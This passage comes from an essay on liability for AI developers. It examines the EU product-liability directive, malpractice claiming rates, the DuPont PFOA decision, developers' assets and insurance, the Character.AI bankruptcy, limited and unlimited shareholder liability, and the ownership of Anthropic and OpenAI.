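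This solution fits AI poorly. The pills were interchangeable, whereas AI models differ in what they can do and how well their safeguards work. Market share is also hard to define for a model that people can download for free and copy. Even if courts could measure it, the incentive would be weak. A developer with a quarter of the market that prevented $100 million of harm from its own models would save only $25 million, and its competitors would save the rest. That is still better than a rule under which nobody pays, but courts would have to adapt the doctrine substantially, perhaps by assigning a larger share of the damages to developers of more dangerous models.

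### Europe's new rules on evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses some of these problems by statute. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive counts software as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

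Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the company has to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

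The court separately presumes that a defect caused the damage when the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that each presumed element is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

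The directive would most help the family in the suicide case, who could demand the logs. A company that withheld them would face a presumption against it. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, so a user who survived could claim too. Misuse is a weaker defense than in America, because a third party's act doesn't reduce the company's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage.

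Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, and not for property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. A hospital or bank whose systems an agent had wrecked would need to rely on other national law. Most of the damage from a large cyberattack might therefore fall outside the directive, though patients injured in the hospital could claim.

The developer of an open-weight model can be liable under the directive. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but charging nothing doesn't by itself exempt a company. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market takes on a manufacturer's liability. The original developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after release, though a claimant could respond that the model's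 safeguards were defective from the start because they were so easy to remove. The directive's presumptions concern the defect and whether it caused the harm, so they don't help a victim identify whose model an anonymous hacker used.

A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense for some products. The defense could bring the rule much closer to negligence for a new and surprising kind of AI failure.

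Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. Within its scope, the directive also bars contracts and national laws from limiting what the company owes the injured person.

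### How few injuries lead to payment in medicine

Researchers have measured several of these losses in medicine. As part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients from New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims across the state. Reviewers found that negligent care had injured 280 of the patients, eight of whom filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent the state, the researchers estimated that 1.53 percent of patients injured by negligence filed claims (confidence interval 0 to 3.2 percent).

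The study's statewide totals were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for each claim. That ratio makes negligently injured patients seem more likely to claim than they were, because most claims in the sample concerned care that the reviewers had not judged to be both harmful and negligent.

A follow-up, *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000), found that 97 percent of patients injured by negligence in those states in 1992 did not sue. Of the 18 patients in the sample who filed claims, 14 had received care with no discernible negligence. The patients who were injured by negligence but did not sue were more likely to be over 75, to be on Medicare or Medicaid, or to have only a minor disability.

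Only about one malpractice claim in three ends in payment, according to Connecticut Public (2016). Applying that rate to the New York figure suggests that about one negligent injury in 200 led to payment. The true share is probably higher, since justified claims should succeed more often. Payments for blameless care don't make up for the claims that injured patients never file, because doctors have less to gain from being careful if they may be sued anyway.

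AI developers might face a higher rate of claims than doctors. One flaw in a model can hurt thousands of users in the same way, so a lawyer who uncovers it can bring many cases with the same evidence. Patients with serious disabilities were also more likely to sue than those with minor ones, which suggests that few large AI disasters would go without a lawsuit. However, people harmed by an AI system may not know whose system it was, whereas hospital patients know who treated them.

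### How delay made pollution pay at DuPont

The medical studies, which show how rarely injured people claim, don't cover how a company responds to those odds. One unusually well documented example is DuPont, a chemical company that used PFOA, also known as C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct a decision that DuPont's executives made in May 1984.

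DuPont already knew that PFOA was toxic, persisted in the environment and built up in human blood, and it had just found the chemical in local drinking water. Its executives could stop using PFOA, install an incinerator to reduce the pollution or carry on as before. They carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984 money. They put the harm to the health of 70,000 nearby residents at $369 million or more, so for society the incinerator was well worth building. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and related health programs, but most of that came in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, those payments were worth only about $100 million when the executives met. Leaving reputation aside,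 the incinerator made financial sense for DuPont only if the executives saw at least a 19 percent chance of having to pay.

High interest rates explain much of this result. Discounted to 1984, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth only about $31 million. At 4 percent interest, DuPont's payments together would have been worth about $390 million, but the incinerator's future running costs would also have counted for more.

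DuPont also tried to keep down its chance of having to pay. An in-house lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. In 1991 executives declined to fund further research into PFOA's effects, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". Recipients of a 1994 memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

Shapira and Zingales don't know what odds the executives had in mind in 1984, but argue that they were probably below 19 percent, because DuPont's eventual payments depended on four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the victims' side. Employees wrote candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which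 allowed scientists to link PFOA to six diseases. If each event had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four happening was 6.25 percent.

That calculation is less convincing than the rest of the study. The seven steps in an AI case are requirements for nearly every plaintiff, but these four events are only the route this lawsuit happened to take. Another lawyer or a regulator might have exposed DuPont another way, so its chance of paying something could have been well above 6.25 percent. The 50 percent figures are also only illustrations.

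DuPont's situation most resembles that of an AI developer whose product harms many people slowly, for example by worsening users' mental health over several years. An AI agent that shuts down a hospital, by contrast, would attract investigators the same day. If DuPont's executives thought their chance of having to pay damages was below 19 percent, even unlimited damages gave them too little reason to buy a $19 million incinerator, so a liability cap would not have changed their decision.

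## What a developer can lose: assets, insurance and bankruptcy

DuPont could pay its liabilities, but some AI developers might not be able to. Someone who wins a lawsuit against a developer can collect only what the developer has, which is the amount A in the precaution formula. Alphabet has enormous assets and many start-ups have almost none, so the same liability cap would affect them very differently.

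### How large a judgment each developer could pay

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, pays for AI research out of its advertising profits. In 2024 the company earned about $100 billion after tax, and it ended the year with about $96 billion in cash and securities it could sell quickly. A $100 billion judgment would have cost it about a year's profit. It could also have borrowed money or sold new shares, so only a much larger judgment would have threatened to bankrupt it.

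Anthropic has funded itself mainly by selling shares to investors. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a step toward listing on the Nasdaq. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic could draw only on its cash, it would therefore resemble the developer with $150 billion in the earlier table.

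Anthropic could pay more than that if investors bought new shares to keep it in business, but they would do so only if they expected the business to be worth more than it owed. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest private funding round, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A disaster that led to a $500 billion judgment would probably reduce that value sharply. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, a figure Parekh (2026) also gives in *AI*. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, although revenue grew by 45 percent in that quarter. By the time a court ruled, Anthropic might be far richer, or it might have spent its cash.

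OpenAI also depends on investors, but outsiders can't yet check its finances in the same way because it has filed for a share sale only confidentially. Parekh expects the sale in 2027.

The next table uses the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster and a precaution that cuts its yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It assumes the developer would certainly be held liable.

| Most the developer could pay | Yearly value of the precaution without a cap | With a $10 billion cap |
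|---|---|---|
| $50 million (a start-up) | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
| $131 billion (Anthropic's cash) | $655 million | $50 million |
| $500 billion or more | $2.5 billion | $50 million |

The cap reduces the precaution's value to the richest developer by 98 percent but makes no difference to the start-up. The main concern about caps is therefore their effect on the largest companies and the best-funded laboratories.

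### How far insurance could help

Insurance lets a developer pay for more harm, but only up to the amount of coverage that insurers will sell. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning suggests that Anthropic doesn't count on insurance to pay for such an incident. It doesn't indicate how likely one is, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

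Developers seem to have bought little insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.06 percent of a $500 billion disaster. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

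Limits on coverage are a problem for Weil's proposal that developers carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. An insurer that covers losses up to $5 billion has a reason to reward precautions that prevent a $2 billion accident. It gains nothing from a precaution that reduces a loss from $500 billion to $100 billion, because it would pay $5 billion either way. Compulsory insurance could still make developers more careful about accidents of ordinary size. For larger losses, someone else would have to price the risk, and Trout proposes that the government do so.

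A developer that sets aside its own money keeps its incentive to take precautions that an insurer couldn't see. But it loses the scrutiny of an insurer that wants to inspect its safeguards before agreeing to a premium.

### Where injured people rank among creditors

When an American company can't pay what it owes, it can file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself under a court's supervision. Filing halts most private lawsuits against the company. Lenders who hold collateral, such as a building or computer chips, have the first claim to its value. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, come next, followed by certain wages and taxes.

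Injured people are normally paid after all of these. They share whatever remains with suppliers and lenders without collateral, in proportion to what each is owed, and shareholders get money only if everyone else has been paid in full. In a liquidation, punitive damages rank below ordinary claims, so Weil's proposed awards for near misses would be among the last debts a failed developer paid.

Suppose a developer has $131 billion left, owes victims $500 billion and owes suppliers $300 billion for breaking computing contracts. If no creditor has collateral and the bankruptcy costs nothing, each creditor receives about 16 cents on the dollar. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would receive about 26 cents.

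The suppliers' share matters a lot to the victims but not to the shareholders, who lose everything either way. The order in which creditors are paid can still affect precaution through lenders. A bank that will be paid before the victims stands to lose less in a disaster, so it has less reason to ask about safety before it lends. If the law put victims first, banks would have more reason to ask, but they would also charge more for loans to risky companies.

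### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters and imitations of celebrities. It raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. Families later sued it over teenagers who had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. On October 12, 2026, its owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

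Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In court, the company cited its high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

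Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing Koebler's reporting, puts the company's monthly spending on computing at $13.8 million in 2024 and $10 million in 2025, while revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after it had cut staff and begun adapting open-weight models instead of training its own. Lawsuits made its position worse, but the bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability destroys AI start-ups that would otherwise succeed.

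The company announced bids from two buyers in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for certain legal claims the company holds and a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. The firm Smirks and Pangs would buy the app, the brand and the models for just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the bids equal about 5 percent of the company's 2023 valuation. A judge will consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete them by the end of the month.

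Creditors may receive much less than the headline sale prices. If losses continued at August's rate, the company would lose $21 million to $24 million between its filing and the end of the year. That is about half the cash the two sales could bring in, before fees for the bankruptcy lawyers and bankers. Disney's $20 million may also be worth less to creditors than it appears. The states objected that a rival bid of $15.2 million would leave creditors better off (Rijo, 2026, *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*).

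Injured users will have to share whatever remains with the company's suppliers and other creditors. The families might recover more from any liability insurance the company has, or from other defendants. Kentucky's attorney general, for example, sued the founders along with the company in January 2026, and a company's bankruptcy doesn't automatically protect its founders.

Injured users probably can't turn to the new owner. The company told the court in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell its assets free of all claims. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its offer was $10 million, also requires the court to find that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions with the product before the sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). A buyer will normally pay more for a business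 without old lawsuits attached, which helps creditors, but the product can then continue under an owner that owes nothing for harm the product has already caused.

On October 14, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy setting out their safety and privacy concerns, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They had negotiated with the company before it filed for bankruptcy but reached no agreement. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they wanted any buyer to check users' ages properly, restrict minors' open-ended chats, and remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists. The company had already restricted minors' chats, but the states pointed out that this was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it.

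The states have had mixed success. In early November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* that the judge planned to overrule their objections to the auction rules. But the court appointed an ombudsman at their urging to examine users' privacy, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company has since announced that it won't transfer the accounts of users under 18. However, the November contract requires that the court's order impose no duties the buyer hasn't accepted. If the judge agrees, keeping the new owner careful will depend on the threat of new lawsuits and state enforcement.

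### Whether investors' money weakens deterrence

Koebler argues that Character.AI's costs resemble those of other AI companies, but that OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Character.AI, can keep raising money. That access to funding could make them less sensitive to damages. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about 1 percent of the cash it now holds, to settle a copyright suit. It could pay without closing a product or laying anyone off.

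But shareholders still lose $1.5 billion even if the payment doesn't disrupt the company. In the precaution formula, a developer has the same reason to avoid a dollar of damages whether that dollar comes from investors, customers or a bank. Ample cash weakens deterrence only if managers value investors' money less than money the company has earned. Some managers may do this, but a large cash balance doesn't prove it.

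Debt seems to make workplaces more dangerous, which weakens the argument that companies funded by share sales are less careful because they have no lender to insist on safety. Lenders do have a reason to dislike gambles, since they share in the losses but not in the profits. But Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, compared American companies' finances with their workers' injury rates and found that injuries rose with a company's debt. Injuries also rose after a company's cash flow fell unexpectedly, and declined when it received unexpected cash. The cash flow results matter because badly run companies may both borrow too much and neglect safety, which could by itself explain the link between debt and injuries.

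If AI developers behave similarly, well-funded ones should spend more on precaution than those short of money. The study is less informative about catastrophes, because workplace injuries are frequent enough for managers to see the results of cutting a safety budget. Money can also often prevent such injuries, by paying for maintenance or training. A frontier developer with $131 billion can easily afford more testing, but it may be unwilling to take the time.

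A high share value also gives owners a great deal to lose. If a developer could raise enough from investors to pay for the whole $500 billion disaster, and had a 30 percent chance of having to pay if it happened, halving the risk of the disaster would be worth $750 million a year to it, compared with $225 million for the developer limited to $150 billion. A cap would therefore remove more of its incentive. This comparison counts only what a court would take. If customers and regulators would put the company out of business after such a disaster anyway, its owners would have a strong reason to take care even under a cap.

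Those owners could also lose a fortune if the company moves too slowly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have Anthropic's models automate AI research, with a warning that the company will fall behind its rivals if this fails. An investor who paid a price based on rapid growth has reason to fear both a disaster and a long delay. If growth stopped, the $800 billion of computing commitments could bring the company close to insolvency. Shareholders might then find a risky release attractive, because they would keep the gains while creditors bore most of any further loss.

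### What happens when companies with few assets do dangerous work

The judgment-proof model predicts that dangerous work will move to companies that can't pay for the harm it causes. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested this prediction in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They studied the number of small corporations in different American industries between 1967 and 1980, when companies' liability for slow-developing diseases was growing. They measured how hazardous each industry was by its workers' exposure to carcinogens. They estimated that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by roughly 20 percent.

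This evidence is only suggestive, because hazardous industries may have attracted small companies for other reasons, such as changes in technology or regulation. Training costs limit how far the same thing can happen in AI, since a shell company with $1 million can't train a frontier model. But it could adapt an open-weight model and sell it as an agent or a companion, much as Character.AI did after it stopped training its own models. A large developer might also leave the riskiest uses of its models to small customers.

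Texas provides stronger evidence because a change in the law there forced companies to back their promises with money. Small oil producers could once drill wells, take the profits, and go bankrupt before paying to plug the wells safely. In the early 2000s the state began to require bonds, under which another company guarantees to pay a set amount if the producer doesn't. A producer with up to ten wells could satisfy the rule with a $25,000 bond, and one with 100 or more needed $250,000. The company issuing the bond charges more, or refuses to issue it, if it expects to have to pay.

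Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to track how producers responded as the bond requirement reached them. Small producers cut their output, and their environmental performance improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, though some expensive production stopped. Limited assets had apparently made producers less careful, and even a modest bond restored some of that care.

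Some of the benefit in Texas came from pushing production toward bigger companies. A similar rule for AI could therefore strengthen the largest developers, which is the danger Shavell saw in minimum asset requirements. A guarantor in Texas could estimate the cost of plugging a well and look up how a producer had treated its previous ones, but a guarantor of a start-up that adapts an open-weight model would have to guess how much harm the product might do and how likely a court would be to blame the start-up for it.

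## Limited liability and diversified shareholders

Shareholders may be able to pay for an accident when their company can't, but the law normally doesn't require them to. Under limited liability, they can lose only the value of their shares, however much harm the company does, while their gains are not capped.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can add $50 billion to its value by rushing a release, but doing so creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, twice the gain, so waiting is better for society. But limited liability means the shareholders can lose only the value of the company. Their expected loss is about $10 billion, so rushing gives them an expected net gain of about $40 billion.

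Limited liability also means that investors have no financial reason to ask about harm beyond what the company could pay. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus covers catastrophes, rogue agents and lost jobs only as possible costs to Anthropic. This focus is expected, since a prospectus exists to inform investors.

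### Making shareholders pay the rest

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, a 1991 paper by the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, proposed that shareholders should pay any damages their company can't. Lenders and suppliers would still have a claim only on the company, since they choose to deal with it and can charge for the risk.

Under a proportional rule, each shareholder would owe a percentage of the unpaid damages equal to the percentage of the company they own. If a hotel fire does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay, an investor with 5 percent of the shares owes $10 million. Under the stricter rule that applies to business partners, that investor could owe the whole $200 million if the other owners had no money. The proportional rule leaves some victims without full compensation when a shareholder can't pay, but investors don't have to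 worry about how rich their fellow shareholders are, and shares can trade normally.

Shareholders could try to escape liability by selling their shares after an accident. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed claims or when managers first realized such claims were very likely, whichever came first. If a company dissolved without a successor before either event, its last shareholders would be liable.

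"Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts" predicts that shareholders could bear the bills, because even a catastrophic judgment would seldom exceed a listed company's value by more than five times. At that limit, someone with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, and an institution with 0.2 percent of its assets there would owe 1 percent of its assets. A court would mostly need to check who owned the shares on the relevant date.

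The rule would greatly increase the money available to pay claims against some AI developers. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). If Anthropic owed $500 billion and could pay $150 billion, Amazon would owe about $51 billion of the rest and Google about $47 billion. If every shareholder could pay, the developer in the earlier example would buy the $1 billion precaution that it skips when only its own $150 billion is at stake.

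Hansmann and Kraakman challenged defenders of limited liability to justify it. In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, they name two scholars who responded, Joseph Grundfest on capital markets and Janet Cooper Alexander on court procedure. The capital markets objection is that risky shares would end up with investors whom American courts can't reach or who have little to lose, because they would never pay the extra damages and so would bid the most. The procedural objection is that a court in one state may lack power over shareholders in other states, let alone abroad. Hansmann and Kraakman had themselves expected disputes about jurisdiction to be among the most troublesome.

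They are less worried that ordinary people would stop buying shares. They point out that nearly all adults drive, even though driving exposes them to unlimited liability. But they concede that large blocks of shares in risky companies would become less attractive, so fewer big shareholders would be watching the managers.

The law professor LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that proportional liability could require thousands of lawsuits to collect from one company's owners. LoPucki would instead make whoever controls a company liable for its wrongs, which usually takes only one suit. Glynn's *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* favors liability for top executives. At Anthropic, LoPucki's rule would probably make the seven co-founders liable, since they control the company through a single special share, but not Amazon and Google, whose shares carry no vote. The founders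 make the company's decisions but could pay far less than Amazon or Google.

Schley dismisses limited liability as a "phantom problem" and asks where all the unpaid victims are. Asbestos victims are one example. Eleven major asbestos companies had gone bankrupt by 1991, and Johns-Manville's bankruptcy created a $1.7 billion trust for its victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, leaving an estimated $6 billion in claims unpaid. Such cases are rare among large companies, as Schley's argument implies, but the dispute over AI liability caps is mainly about rare and very large losses.

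### What parent companies did when their liability fell

A parent company is a shareholder too, and limited liability normally protects it from its subsidiaries' debts. A change in that protection let economists measure how owners respond to it.

The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay for cleanups, which cost an average of $43 million each. If a subsidiary couldn't pay, the government could sometimes pursue its parent as the site's operator, but federal appeals courts disagreed about when. In some regions a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that ordinary oversight of a subsidiary doesn't make the parent liable as an operator. The ruling gave parents more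 protection in the first group of regions but changed little in the second.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003, using the emissions that plants must report to the government. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The main analysis makes comparisons among plants that share a parent and among plants that use the same chemicals, so a change in one company's fortunes or in the use of one chemical shouldn't distort the results.

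After the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parent companies had gained liability protection, relative to other plants. The increase was about 17 percent at plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company had no increase, which makes local economic conditions an unlikely explanation. The percentages are approximate, partly because nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution.

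The extra pollution came from less precaution, since neither output nor employment changed noticeably. Over the whole period, before and after the ruling, plants changed their production process to reduce a chemical's waste in about 5 percent of records. Akey and Appel estimate that the ruling lowered this rate by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. Plants continued to improve their operating habits, such as record keeping, as they had before.

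The response came mainly from subsidiaries with weaker credit. The theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. The response also came mainly from companies whose executive pay rewarded a volatile share price. Akey and Appel urge caution about these comparisons because the groups also differed in other ways.

The ruling worked much like a cap on a parent company's liability at the value of its subsidiary. Parents took fewer precautions even though the cleanup bills might have been decades away and other pollution rules still applied. Their response is evidence against the claim that companies ignore distant liability. However, the effect was modest. Superfund also doesn't require proof of negligence, so parents had more to fear from it than an AI developer has from most lawsuits. And a parent can approve or refuse a plant's new equipment, which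 a pension fund with a thousandth of a company's shares can't do.

### Owners of the whole market

Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies. A fund with 1 percent of its money in an AI developer loses at most 1 percent of its value if the developer fails. Armour and Gordon explain in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that diversified shareholders therefore want a company to take more risks than a sole owner would, as long as the risks affect only that company. Managers would be more careful because their careers depend on one company, so boards use share-based pay to encourage them to take more risk.

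The fund's interests change if an accident would hurt the whole economy. Suppose the accident would wipe out the developer and cut the value of every other share by 20 percent, so that the fund loses about 21 percent. A rushed release would raise the developer's value by 10 percent if nothing goes wrong. An investor with everything in the developer, who cares only about the average return, gains from rushing if the chance of the accident is below about 9 percent, but the fund gains only if the chance is below about 0.5 percent.

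The fund would lose that money even if the developer owed no damages, so a liability cap wouldn't remove this reason for caution. Liability would give the fund little extra reason for caution if the victims were other listed companies, because damages would only move money between its holdings, but it would give more if the victims were people whose injuries don't affect share prices.

Armour and Gordon wrote after the 2008 financial crisis that the banks whose executives had the strongest incentives to raise the share price had taken the greatest risks and suffered the greatest losses. Tort law did not restrain these banks, partly because it rarely compensates purely financial losses. If an AI agent disabled a payment network, thousands of shops that lost a day's sales might similarly have no claim. Armour and Gordon suggest making directors and executives liable to their own company when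 their misconduct contributes to large losses, although they are much surer of the problem than of this remedy.

Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* applies the same reasoning to climate change, arguing that index funds should press companies to reduce risks to the whole market because this benefits the funds' own investors. Enriques and Romano want corporate law to use diversified investors to help prevent catastrophes at companies central to the economy, while leaving other companies to maximize their own value. Frontier developers may count as central if much of the economy comes to depend on a few models.

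Gordon (2023) uses *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* to answer an objection directors might raise, that their job is to serve the company, not its shareholders' other investments. In that case, an oil company made its subsidiary pay out cash that the subsidiary could have spent on exploration. Gordon suggests that if directors can accommodate a controlling shareholder in this way, they can also accommodate diversified ones. The comparison is imperfect because Sinclair's subsidiary paid its minority shareholders the same dividend per share, whereas delaying a release to protect shareholders' other investments would give nothing to an investor who owned only the developer. Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, expects friction between diversified shareholders and undiversified ones such as hedge funds.

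Fund managers also have weak reasons to act. Suppose a manager of a $1 trillion fund could remove a 1 percent chance of a 20 percent market crash. This would be worth $2 billion to the fund's investors, but a manager who charges 0.1 percent a year would gain only about $2 million in annual fees, before paying for experts to challenge an AI developer. Rival funds would benefit just as much without doing anything. A manager who expects investors to judge the fund on this year's returns has even less reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that may be ten years away.

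Diversified shareholders may even want AI developers to move faster, because they also own shares in the banks, drugmakers and retailers that hope to profit from better models. If a faster release would raise the whole market by 1 percent, the fund in the example would gain from it unless the chance of a 20 percent crash was above a certain limit. That limit is nearly 5 percent, about ten times the earlier one. Diversification makes an owner count more of both the harm and the benefit, and which matters more depends on the same disputed estimates of catastrophic risk that are a problem for Weil's punitive damages and Trout's insurance fee.

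### Who owns the AI developers

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's suppliers bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public sale, with Google and Nvidia each taking $10 billion. The shares gain a vote only when the suppliers sell them.

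Several of the same companies have invested in OpenAI. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, puts Amazon's stake at roughly 5 percent. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent, though that figure may not reflect the shares OpenAI has sold this year.

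| Investor | Interest in Anthropic | Interest in OpenAI | Related business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting | About 5% | Cloud computing, its own models |
| Google | 13.4%, non-voting | None reported | Cloud computing, its own models |
| Microsoft | Part of the $26 billion purchase | Up to 27% | Cloud computing |
| Nvidia | $10 billion of non-voting shares | $30 billion investment | AI chips |

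*Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) calls stakes in AI developers hedges on the technology companies' own AI work. If a lawsuit ruined Anthropic, Google would lose shares worth about $147 billion, but some of Anthropic's customers would switch to Google's models, offsetting part of the loss. Google and Amazon could also claim as creditors alongside the injured people, because Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power.

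An accident that turned the public against AI in general would hurt these companies much more, because it would reduce the value of all their stakes and their sales of chips and computing. So they have some of the broad owner's reasons for caution, but they would also lose from an industry-wide slowdown. Lichtenberg reports that cloud marketplaces, which take a fee on each sale, brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Without votes, the cloud companies could press for more testing only by making it a condition of their supply contracts, and the fees they earn give them a reason not to.

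Venture capital funds invest in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. For these funds, a ruinous lawsuit is another way for a start-up to fail. If a start-up has a 90 percent chance of closing within ten years, damages that arrive later would cost its investors something in only one case in ten. Such a fund therefore has little reason to pay for precautions against harms that emerge slowly, like DuPont's. This matters most for small companies that adapt other developers' models. A fund that invested early in Anthropic or OpenAI may now have most of its wealth in that one company, and so have a great deal to protect.

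Founders and long-serving staff who own shares also lose when the company's value falls, but those with recent stock options may not. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it pays off if the share price soars and costs nothing further if the price collapses. Akey and Appel's finding about executive pay suggests that this difference can affect precaution.

If a founder's wealth is nearly all in Anthropic shares, a $500 billion judgment would reduce that wealth by about a third at the November valuation, even if investors' view of the business didn't change. With a $10 billion cap, the founder would lose less than 1 percent. A fund with 1 percent of its money in Anthropic would lose about 0.3 percent without the cap and almost nothing with it. A cap therefore weakens the financial incentive to avoid liability more for the people who run the company than for diversified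 shareholders.

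## Nonprofits and mission-driven leaders facing lawsuits

Shareholders may lose money when a developer is sued, but its leaders decide how much precaution it takes. At Anthropic and OpenAI, those leaders can put a public mission ahead of profit, and OpenAI has promised that its directors will do so on safety questions. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, has no comparable arrangement.

### Who can turn down profit

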